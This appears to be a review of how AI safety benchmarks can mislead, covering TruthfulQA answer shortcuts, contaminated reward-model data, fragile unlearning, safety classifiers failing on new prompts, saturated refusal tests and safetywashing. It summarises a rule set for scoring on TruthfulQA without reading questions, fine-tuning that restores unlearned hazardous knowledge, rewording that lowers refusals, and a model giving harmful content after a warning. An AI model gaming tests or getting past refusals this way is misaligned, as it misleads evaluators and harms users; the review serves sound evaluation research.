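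The maintainers had good reason to be cautious when they wrote that models were "possibly" trained on benchmark data. Alina Lozovskaia, one of them, told InfoQ in *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that "no algorithmic method is well established yet" for detecting contamination. The team relied partly on users, who were quick to report suspicious scores. An unusually high score can prompt an inquiry, but it may also come from a good model. The evidence on Zephyr and Notus was stronger because anyone could search their public training data.

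Some models moved as many as 59 places in the new ranking, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*. The maintainers had also changed the subjects the tests covered and how they averaged scores, so the movement cannot all be attributed to contamination. Five well-known models near the top kept relatively stable positions.

The six new tests covered harder knowledge questions, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. None tested truthfulness, so the most visible ranking of open models no longer gave developers a reason to raise their truthfulness scores, whether by making models more truthful or by fitting them to the test. The leaderboard closed the following year. In a March 2025 post, the Hugging Face user burtenshaw declared it retired and pointed readers to rankings that others maintained. TruthfulQA stayed in use in other test suites and rankings.

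### Right answers without the questions

Changes in how people used the multiple-choice version created another problem. In 2021 Lin and colleagues separately calculated how likely a model was to produce each answer, so the model never compared the options. Later testers usually showed the model all the options together and asked it to choose. Lin and colleagues had written many of the wrong answers as paraphrases of each other, and a model shown all the options can exploit that similarity.

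Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, described how to do it without reading the question:

1. Discard any answer that implies another answer on the list. Only one can be right, so if "it is about smoking weed" and "it is about smoking marijuana" both appear, neither is.
2. Look for the odd one out among the answers.
3. Guess at random within whichever step leaves fewer options.

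Turner estimated that these rules would answer 79.6% of a 256-question subset correctly, compared with 22.4% for random guessing. A language model that applied the rules without seeing the questions scored 66.6%, above the 60% that GPT-4 scored at its release with the questions visible. Turner later added that 79.6% might be a slight overestimate, because Alex Cloud had pointed out a logical flaw in the original version of the first rule.

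Turner had shown a draft to the benchmark's authors, who fixed the test promptly. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) cut each question to one true and one false answer, chosen by hand to be similar in length and form where possible. They also checked whether models had been using the shortcuts. Nearly all the models they tried scored higher on the new version, so the extra options didn't seem to have given useful clues. They concluded that past results were probably valid.

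That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing gives 50% with two options and much less with five or six. Scores should therefore rise on the new two-option version even if some models had benefited from the shortcuts in the old one. The close agreement between models' scores on the two versions is better evidence, because a model that relied heavily on the shortcuts should have scored worse on the new version relative to the others.

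Evans and colleagues suggested that TruthfulQA, or questions like it, could be a useful target for training models to be truthful. This is reasonable if the aim is a better model, but the score is then no longer independent evidence that the training worked.

The revised version was soon found to have shortcuts too. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model on half of the answer pairs, without the questions, and tested it on the other half. It picked the true answer 83% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from legitimate knowledge, since a language model can often recognise a misconception without seeing the question.

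*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) removed that possibility by using a simple statistical rule with no information about the world. The rule uses only six features of an answer, such as its length, the number of negations and the amount of hedging, yet it chose correctly 68.9% of the time. Negation supplied most of the signal, because the natural reply to a question about a myth is often "No". A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. According to the paper's project page, the rule scored higher than 16 of the 18 models on one public TruthfulQA ranking in September 2026, although the rule, unlike the models, was not answering the questions.

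These results show that the test leaks its answers, but not that highly ranked models exploit the leak. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model which sees the question need not use the shortcut. Namjoo and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They removed the test pairs that most gave away the answer, keeping 476 of 790, and re-ranked 14 models on the rest. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.83, so only about 8 of the 91 pairs of models changed order. If the ranking had depended mainly on these cues, removing them should have changed it much more.

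Namjoo and colleagues trained several classifiers on the full TruthfulQA set and then tested them on 131 new questions in which the false answer had the negations, hedging and extra length. One built on the Llama 3.2 model got 26.7% right. When it was trained on the cleaned set instead, it got 45.0%, and four other classifiers also improved significantly. On ordinary new questions, the choice of training set made no clear difference. Developers who used TruthfulQA as training data could therefore teach a model to favour answers that sound cautious while its test score rose.

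### Leaked prompts in the ranking of reward models

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers so that it learns to produce ones that score well. If the reward model scores dangerous answers above safe ones, the chatbot may learn to give dangerous answers. RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, measures how often each one gives the higher score to the better of two answers to the same prompt. Safety is one of its four categories, alongside ordinary chat, difficult chat and reasoning.

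In September 2024 the developer Skywork released 80,000 answer pairs for training reward models. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* recounts that a Skywork reward model had reached the top of RewardBench. The RewardBench team then told Skywork that about 5,000 of the prompts, from a collection called Magpie Ultra, might overlap with the test. The check looked for runs of more than seven consecutive words shared by a training prompt and a test prompt, which catches copies and near-copies but misses a thorough paraphrase.

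Nobody seems to have copied the prompts from RewardBench deliberately. Magpie collections consist of prompts generated by a language model, in this case one of Meta's Llama models. Nathan Lambert of the RewardBench team thought it likely that Meta had trained Llama on some of the same prompts and that Llama had then reproduced them, but said their exact origin needed more investigation. If he is right, a developer who never downloads a benchmark can still train on its test items through the output of another company's model.

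Skywork removed the overlapping pairs, released a second version of the dataset and retrained its reward models. Scores rose in safety and every other category except ordinary chat. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) suggests that many of the removed pairs had preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. Only the prompts overlapped, and the answers came from elsewhere, so a reward model could have been learning to prefer answers that RewardBench counts as worse. There is no sign that the contamination had put Skywork at the top.

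A later Skywork reward model raised suspicion for a different reason. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for mislabelled test items by finding those where stronger models agreed with the official answer less often than weaker ones did. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench and its successor. One flagged item is a question about business etiquette in Japan, and its official best answer says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. A panel of strong models judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled.

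A reward model with good judgement should disagree with such labels. Other reward models agreed with them 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 agreed 78% of the time. This is more telling than a high score would be, because better judgement can't explain choosing wrong answers more often. The 40 million answer pairs the model was trained on came from public sources and may have included test items by accident, or its developers may have chosen data and settings that did well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel say that the models' responses alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

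### Unlearning that depends on the wording of the test

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model forget particular material, such as private data or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and WMDP, have dominated this work. TOFU contains questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, then try to make it forget some but not the rest. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. A successful method should lower a model's score on these questions to near 25%, the score expected from guessing, without lowering its score on general knowledge.

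Developers are supposed to train against the content of an unlearning benchmark, so a good score is weak evidence of unlearning unless the forgetting extends beyond the published questions. To test whether it does, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) made small, harmless changes to two such benchmarks in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. The standard tests ask about the forgotten and the retained material separately. They introduced loose connections between the two, for instance by asking about both in one prompt. In some cases the supposedly forgotten information came back. In others, the model did much worse on material it was meant to keep than the original scores had indicated.

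Other studies point to the same weakness. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of the hazardous ability in models treated with RMU, a method introduced together with WMDP, by training them further on ten unrelated examples. The treatment had therefore largely hidden the knowledge instead of deleting it. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that using a random 5% of the material to be forgotten could produce about the same benchmark result as using all of it. They traced much of the effect to keywords. A method that makes a model respond badly to certain words can pass a test full of those words, which would also explain why mixing the two kinds of material causes problems.

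None of these studies shows that researchers designed their methods to beat the benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues argue that the benchmarks are vague about what a model should forget, which makes it easy to design a method that overfits to the given questions. A researcher who keeps whichever version scores best could produce such a method in good faith, as researchers did with the failed image-classifier defences.

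### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Many companies put a safety classifier in front of a chatbot. The classifier is a smaller model that labels each prompt or answer as safe or harmful and blocks the harmful ones. Developers compare their classifiers on public collections of harmful prompts, which are also an obvious source of training data.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public classifiers from companies including Meta, Google and Alibaba on 1,445 prompts, some from public benchmarks and others new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 dropped only 6.5 points, so a buyer who relied on the overall ranking would have picked a classifier that handled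 unfamiliar attacks far worse.

Young suggests that contamination of the training data may explain the gap. The measurements fit that explanation but don't rule out others. The new prompts used kinds of attack that the public collections may hardly cover, so a classifier could fail on them even if it had never seen a public test item. The new prompts may also have been harder, as Recht and colleagues' new pictures were. To separate the effects of memorisation and difficulty, researchers would need new prompts written to the same specification as the public ones, or a search of each classifier's training data. Other defences also gave much less protection in later tests, where attackers adapted to each defence, than fixed sets of attacks had indicated.

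## Refusal benchmarks reach their ceiling, 2023 to 2026

A model can score close to 100% on a refusal test without having trained on it, if the test consists of requests that chatbots already decline. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests from 2023, was such a test from the start. Its successors were harder, but by 2026 three of the four refusal datasets on Stanford University's safety leaderboard barely separated the models any more. When scores are near the ceiling, rankings depend on small differences, and several studies in 2026 examined what those differences mean.

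### AdvBench and requests that models already refused

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench to measure an attack that makes chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. One part contains 500 harmful sentences, which the attacker tries to make the model produce word for word. The other part, the one relevant to studies of refusal, contains about 500 harmful instructions on themes such as cybercrime and misinformation. An attack achieves nothing if the model would have complied anyway, so AdvBench needed requests that most chatbots refuse when asked directly.

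As a baseline, Zou and colleagues tested five commercial models on 388 AdvBench instructions without any attack. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% and GPT-4 with 8.0%, while Google's PaLM 2 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude complied with none. A leaderboard of refusal rates on these plain requests would have started in July 2023 with three models tied at 100%.

The scoring was also crude. A model was supposed to fail if it made a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction, which might take a human to judge, but the usual AdvBench score came from a program that searched responses for set phrases of refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that this method agreed with human labels on about 70% of responses. When a model began by refusing and then complied, the method was right only 45% of the time. When the response was a harmless paragraph about something else, it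 was right 28% of the time, presumably because the program counted text without an apology as compliance. The permitted length of a response could also change the measured success of an attack by up to 30%. With errors this large, a gap of one or two points between models on AdvBench means very little.

### HarmBench and its rules

Mazeika and colleagues designed HarmBench as a broader replacement with better scoring. They wrote 510 harmful requests, guided by the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, and tried to remove any that people might plausibly make for good reasons. Of these, 200 are standard requests similar to AdvBench's, 100 ask for copyrighted text and 110 come with a picture. The other 100 are contextual requests, which come with supporting material. For example, one gives a voter's personal details and asks for a false message to that voter about election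 fraud.

The contextual requests ask for help that a search engine can't easily give. When a team member searched Google for answers, they found them for 10 of 20 sampled AdvBench requests and none of 20 contextual ones.

For most requests, a model fails if it clearly tries to do what the user asked, even if it does so badly, such as by writing malicious code that doesn't run. A model that only discusses the request passes. For this part of the test, Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier that agreed with human labels 93% of the time.

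The copyright requests follow a stricter rule, under which a model fails only if its response contains the protected text. Being less capable does help here, because a small model that never memorised a song can't reproduce its words. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models failed more of these requests, and suspected that memorisation was the reason.

To prevent targeted tuning, HarmBench also reserved 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and barred researchers from tuning attacks or defences on the test requests or on any with the same meaning. Some earlier researchers had optimised their attacks against the same judge that later scored them, so HarmBench included a second classifier for use during development. But, as with TruthfulQA, nobody can enforce these rules once the test is public.

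The rule about meaning is hard to apply even in good faith. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), a study of safety training, used 250 AdvBench requests as training data and compared them with HarmBench's before testing. No request appeared in both sets, but some had related aims, so the study doesn't claim that the sets are fully independent in meaning. Some overlap is to be expected because Mazeika and colleagues modelled HarmBench's standard requests partly on AdvBench. A model trained on AdvBench might do well on HarmBench because it recognises harmful requests in general, or because the two sets are alike.

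An experiment in HarmBench shows that training can help most against the attack it targets. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist a single automated attack. That attack then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% against the next most resistant models. The training also helped against other attacks, but less against those that worked differently.

### HELM Safety combines five tests

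In November 2024 Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched the HELM Safety leaderboard. Developers rarely reported the same safety tests, so Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, in *HELM Safety*, ran five of them on 24 well-known models:

| Test | Items at launch | What earns marks |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 | Right answers to multiple-choice questions that invite social stereotypes |
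| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | Harmless responses to plainly harmful requests |
| HarmBench | 321 | Harmless responses to harmful requests |
| Anthropic Red Team | 38,961 | Harmless responses to people's attempts to provoke bad behaviour |
| XSTest | 450 | Helpful answers to safe prompts, harmless responses to unsafe ones |

Language models judge the responses on every test except BBQ, and the leaderboard averages the results into one score. Kaiyom and colleagues included SimpleSafetyTests, a set of requests that almost anyone would consider harmful, as a rough lower bound and did not expect it to be difficult. A model that fails many of these requests has an obvious problem, but a perfect score does little to distinguish a model from others.

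### Putting a number on saturation

Akhtar and colleagues calculate their saturation index from the best score on a benchmark (s₁), the fifth-best (s₅) and the number of test items (n):

1. Replace n with a smaller, effective number of items, n_eff = n^α. The default is α = 0.5, which gives the square root of n.
2. Find the standard error of the gap, SE = √[(s₁(1 - s₁) + s₅(1 - s₅))/n_eff].
3. Divide the gap by its standard error, R = (s₁ - s₅)/SE.
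4. Convert the result to an index between 0 and 1, S = exp(-R²).

S equals 1 when the top five models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low from 0.01, moderate from 0.3, high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

Suppose the best model refuses 99% of 400 harmful requests and the fifth-best refuses 97%. The first step turns 400 items into 20, but one could also calculate the index with all 400, by setting α to 1:

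| | Default, 20 effective items | All 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 4.4 points | 1.0 point |
| R | 0.45 | 2.03 |
| R² | 0.21 | 4.10 |
| S | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Category | High | Low |

The same gap in scores is just larger than the usual 95% margin with all 400 items, but with 20 items it is less than half a standard error and could easily be chance.

Akhtar and colleagues chose the smaller number because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would hardly ever count as saturated if the index used their full item counts. As a result, the index can class models as indistinguishable when they aren't. On a benchmark of 40,000 independent items, which the default setting treats as 200, the scores of the first and fifth models could differ by more than eight ordinary standard errors and the benchmark would still count as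 highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues used this default when they counted 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, including 14 in the very high category. The choice of α made little difference to how the benchmarks ranked by saturation, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the orders at 0.5 and 1. However, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks, but the count of 29 depends heavily on α, which has no single right value.

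The formula also has no term for the maximum possible score. If the two models in the example had scored 59% and 57%, S would be 0.98 under the default setting, higher than for 99% and 97%, even though both models would be failing about two requests in five. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than true saturation, but telling the two apart requires looking at the scores themselves.

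Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, with 54.5% of those more than five years old in the high or very high categories, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. The trend is weak and not statistically significant, so it is little evidence that years of competition saturate a benchmark. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this is partly a result of the formula, because more items give a smaller standard error and a lower S for the same scores.

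In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out that saturation depends on the models compared and the testing method, and that saturation alone doesn't make a benchmark invalid. A refusal test that no longer separates the best commercial models may still expose a badly trained one.

### An audit of HELM Safety

By 2026 HELM Safety covered many more models than at its launch. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (October 2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues audited the results of 81 of them. They counted a response as a pass only if both of the leaderboard's judges, two language models, gave it full marks. Even so, the mean pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic Red Team and the harmful prompts from XSTest, with nearly every model passing nearly every item. The mean on HarmBench was lower, at 0.67.

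So HarmBench is the only one of the four that still tells a reader much about differences in refusal between these models. Stewart and colleagues asked whether its results reflect a single trait, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. If they do, it should be possible to predict which requests a model passes from one number for that model, together with some information about each request. In the basic version of this idea, the chance that a model passes a request is

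P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b))),

where θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the request, and a is how sharply the request separates models with a high θ from those with a low one. The main alternative gives each model three values of θ, one for standard requests, one for contextual requests and one for copyright requests. Each request then depends on only one of the three.

More numbers always help to fit results that one has already seen, even if they only capture noise. To allow for this, Stewart and colleagues tested the two versions on results they had kept back:

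1. They arranged the passes and failures in a table with 81 rows, one for each model, and 398 columns, one for each request.
2. They hid a random fifth of the table and estimated θ, a and b from the rest.
3. They used these estimates to predict the chance of a pass in each hidden cell.
4. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is the average of -ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better.

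A predicted 80% chance of a pass costs 0.22 if the model passes and 1.61 if it fails, so confident mistakes are expensive. Predicting 67% for every cell, with no knowledge of the model or the request, would give a log-loss of about 0.63. Stewart and colleagues repeated the procedure with five different random splits and found these averages:

| Version | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|
| One trait (best of several variants) | 0.322 |
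| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven traits, by subject | 0.255 |

The three-trait version beat the best one-trait version on all five splits. The typical probability it gave to the true result was about 77%, compared with 72% for the one-trait version. The seven-trait version, which uses subjects such as cybercrime and harassment, did almost no better than the three-trait version. The data therefore show that one trait is too few, but not how many there are.

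Much of the difficulty seems to come from the copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the total. Models' tendencies on standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, while their tendencies on copyright requests correlated with those at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training. When they removed the copyright requests and refitted the rest, two traits still predicted better than one on every split, but the improvement was small (0.278 against 0.293). They don't claim this proves two separate kinds of refusal. A buyer could reasonably use HarmBench's standard and contextual results as a rough guide to refusal, and would do better to look at the copyright results separately.

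Stewart and colleagues used the same data to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, matching models that had a similar overall tendency to refuse. The two groups still differed on 13 requests. When the researchers instead matched models by their tendency to refuse each type of request, only one difference remained. If a developer had tuned its models to a few particular HarmBench requests, some of these differences might have persisted, so the comparison gives no clear sign of such tuning. It would miss tuning that helped with every request of one type, since that would look like a stronger tendency to refuse.

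These results apply to HELM's version of HarmBench, which uses language models as judges instead of HarmBench's own classifiers. Models from one developer share training methods, so the 81 models are not independent cases.

### Old rankings compared with new prompts

SSP-Bench, published by Deniz and colleagues in September 2026, tested whether a safety ranking based on published prompts holds when the prompts are new. The old ranking came from aiXamine, a leaderboard that averages nine published safety tests. For the new one, a language model wrote harmful requests based on a database of real AI incidents. The program tried the requests on three small models to steer away from ones that were too easy, and a larger panel helped select requests on which models disagreed. Two people checked 200 of the results, and both of their labels matched the automatic label in 93.5% of cases.

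Across 24 models, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the old safety ranking and the new one was -0.016, which is no relation at all. Several models with excellent published scores did badly on the new prompts, and one with a poor published score did very well:

| Model | Published tests | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
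| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

Deniz and colleagues traced most of the disagreement to averaging tests that measure different things, a simpler explanation than developers fitting their models to the published tests. Seven of the nine published tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other two are content moderation tests, which measure whether a classifier finds harmful language in what the model writes. Models that refused more tended to do worse on the moderation tests. The researchers suggest this is because a refusal gives the classifier little to score. Averaging all nine tests therefore cancelled out these opposite tendencies.

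When Deniz and colleagues removed the two moderation tests, the correlation rose from -0.016 to 0.670. Ignoring ties, this means that the share of model pairs in opposite order on the two lists fell from about 51% to about 17%. By this rough count, two thirds of the disagreement came from mixing different properties in one score and would exist even if no developer had seen the published tests.

The remaining third is harder to explain. When Deniz and colleagues generated the safety prompts three separate times, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of about 0.93, so chance differences between sets of new prompts explain only a little of it. Some may come from fitting to the published tests, the greater difficulty of the new prompts, or the crowding of published scores near the ceiling, where a point or two changes a model's rank. The correlation between the published and new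 rankings is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.478 to 0.841. And no rank correlation can detect fitting that raises every model's score by the same amount, because the order stays the same.

Deniz and colleagues repeated the comparison with HELM Safety, but the result doesn't support their claim that mixed scores distort safety leaderboards in general. On the ten models that both leaderboards covered, HELM's overall score had a correlation of 0.600 with the ranking on the new prompts, while the average of its refusal tests alone had a correlation of 0.511. The mixed score therefore agreed with the new ranking on two more of the 45 pairs of models. XSTest correlated negatively with the new ranking (-0.511) because it also gives marks for answering harmless requests, but it didn't ruin HELM's average. The harm from mixing depends on which tests a leaderboard combines and which models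 it compares.

Saturation can also hide differences between models from the same company. Google's Gemma-3 models come in several sizes, and on the published tests the smallest scored 93.3% and the largest 92.2%, a gap of 1.1 points. On the new prompts they scored 93.8% and 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points. In a separate set of attacks, Deniz and colleagues saw the largest model add an ethical warning and then give the harmful content in full.

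Some of this widening comes from the method, because SSP-Bench favours prompts on which models disagree. But the selection didn't use the Gemma-3 models' results. Even when Deniz and colleagues picked prompts at random from the same pool, 85% of model pairs differed by more than one point, compared with 94% for the selected prompts. So selection explains only a small part of how well the new test separates models, although the pool had already been steered away from easy requests.

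New prompts don't always change a ranking much. On SSP-Bench's factual questions, the top four and bottom three of the 14 models in its main comparison kept their exact places. The published scores on those questions ranged from 33% to 84%, so they were not crowded at the top. The published privacy scores were also well spread, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from second place to eleventh. On average, models revealed personal details 94% of the time when asked to paraphrase a document, but only 15% of the time when a prompt imitated a database query. A single privacy score therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind it includes.

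### Alarming words and repeated requests

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, February 2026) reported that the low attack success rates on AdvBench (a mean of 3.86%) and HarmBench (10.55%) depend heavily on overtly alarming wording, which people with harmful aims have good reason to avoid.

Many of AdvBench's 520 requests are also near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter found that more than 45% had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another request, on a scale where 1 means identical, and more than 11% were almost exact copies. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of mathematics problems from GSM8K. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at that threshold, though a GSM8K sample of the same size as HarmBench had only 3.5%.

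Duplicates make a score look more precise than it is. The usual standard error formula assumes that items are independent, but a model that refuses one request will almost certainly refuse its near-copy. If AdvBench's 520 requests carried only as much information as 130 independent ones, the true margin of error would be twice the calculated one. This partly justifies using an effective number of items like the one in Akhtar and colleagues' index, though the right reduction depends on how repetitive a benchmark is and isn't necessarily the square root.

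Refusal rates depend on the type of request as well as its wording. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of prompts that ask for malicious code, including AdvBench, and concludes that refusal rates from different sets aren't comparable. It cites unpublished tests by Young and Moody in which thirteen coding models refused almost every request to explain something harmful, such as how malicious software spreads, but complied more often when asked to write the working program. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 points. All thirteen models would score near the ceiling on a benchmark made up mostly of requests for explanations.

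These results show that AdvBench is a narrow test, but they don't show that developers tuned their models to pass it. Tuning is an unlikely explanation for the earliest scores, because the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Zou and colleagues tested were from March 2023, four months before AdvBench was published. They already refused 98% and 92% of its plain requests. Ordinary safety training can produce such results, because its examples of harmful requests probably contain much the same alarming phrases. Later models may well have been trained on AdvBench, as the model in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* openly was. But Golchin and Wetter's average of 3.86% across ten models is no better than the five commercial models' average of about 2% in 2023. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and judges, but tuning could hardly have improved the score.

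## What rising safety scores measure, 2024 to 2026

GPT-4's early score on AdvBench shows that a model can do well on a safety benchmark without targeted tuning. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety work. Larger models know more facts and follow instructions better, which helps on some safety tests. On others, a model can score higher by refusing more requests of every kind. Since 2024, researchers have compared results across many models and tests to see how much of the scores these two effects explain.

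### One capability score for each model

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely safety scores follow general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and then did the following:

1. They rescaled the scores on each capability test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models.
2. They found the set of weights, one per test, that made the weighted total vary as much as possible between models. Statisticians call this total the first principal component.
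3. They used each model's weighted total as its capability score.
4. They reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each safety test and the capability scores.

The weighted total captured 71% of the variation in the 12 tests, so a single number summarises them fairly well. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the set, scored 4.85 on this total, and the tiny Qwen 1.5 0.5B scored -7.56.

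As a yardstick, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. A safety test with a similar figure ranks models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low. A selection of their results shows how widely safety tests differ:

| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
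| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear context | Answering correctly when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | -0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | -0.37 |
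| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | -0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help with weapons | -0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study were closely correlated with capability. A test's subject doesn't reliably indicate which half it belongs to, since the two parts of BBQ, a test of social bias, fall at opposite ends of the range of correlations. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while scores on tests of behaviour often don't, but they advise measuring the correlation each time.

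The Brier score, which researchers often use to measure calibration, also rewards accuracy because of how it is calculated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the first is right more often. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration.

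### Does greater capability make a model safer?

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA and ETHICS scores rise, and announce that the model is safer, although it had only made the model more capable. A leaderboard built on such tests would show the same rise. Safetywashing doesn't require any intent to mislead. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind and other developers have reported the clear-context half of BBQ as a safety result, although BBQ's designers included that half only for comparison.

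A more capable model may really be safer. If a model stops repeating medical myths, people who ask it about their health are better off, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve truthfulness and reduce accidents, but argue that overall risk may not fall, because the same gains make a model more useful to someone planning an attack, as the WMDP results suggest. They add that if larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else.

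The two positions are compatible. An improvement in truthfulness is real even though TruthfulQA scores have a 0.81 correlation with capability. But because of that correlation, the improvement is weak evidence that the developer worked on safety, and it is no evidence about risks that grow with capability. A buyer who wants accurate answers can use the score, but a regulator can learn little from it about whether safety is keeping pace with capability.

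The correlations don't prove that capability caused the higher scores either, because companies with the most capable models may also have done the most safety training. But chat training can't be the whole explanation. TruthfulQA scores also followed capability among base models, which haven't yet been trained as chatbots, with a correlation of 0.70. In 2021, however, the larger models in a family tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, so the relationship isn't fixed. The low correlations are also less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, a correlation of -0.31 has a 95% interval of roughly -0.6 to 0.1, so the true correlation could easily be zero.

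A model's capability can also affect its safety score through the judge, the model that grades its replies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on tasks with very short answers, such as multiple-choice questions. Some of the models then replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a single letter gives no help with a harmful request. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, and their measured safety fell as a result.

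Scores on newer tests of behaviour tend to correlate weakly with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful tools, reports a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and was also among the models most likely to choose harmful tools.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that, across ten models in ten languages, higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, went with lower attack success rates (a correlation of -0.47). This raw correlation can mislead, because some models do better than others on both measures, and models in general do better on both in certain languages. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was -0.03, so a model that was unusually knowledgeable in a particular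 language was no harder to attack in it. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues, who compared models with each other, but it suggests that extra knowledge by itself does little to stop attacks.

### Item response theory

These studies mostly compare whole-test scores, in which every item counts equally. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, examines individual items. The HELM Safety audit used its two-parameter formula for the chance of passing an item:

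P = 1/(1 + exp(-a(θ - b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. On a refusal test, "ability" means the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which needn't involve any skill. Take two requests of the same difficulty, b = 0.5, one with a discrimination of 2 and the other with 0.5:

| Model's ability θ | Chance of passing if a = 2 | Chance of passing if a = 0.5 |
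|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | 12% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 62% |

A model whose ability equals a request's difficulty always has a 50% chance of passing. The strongest model's chance of passing is 76 points higher than the weakest model's on the first request, but only 24 points higher on the second, so passing the first is better evidence of high ability.

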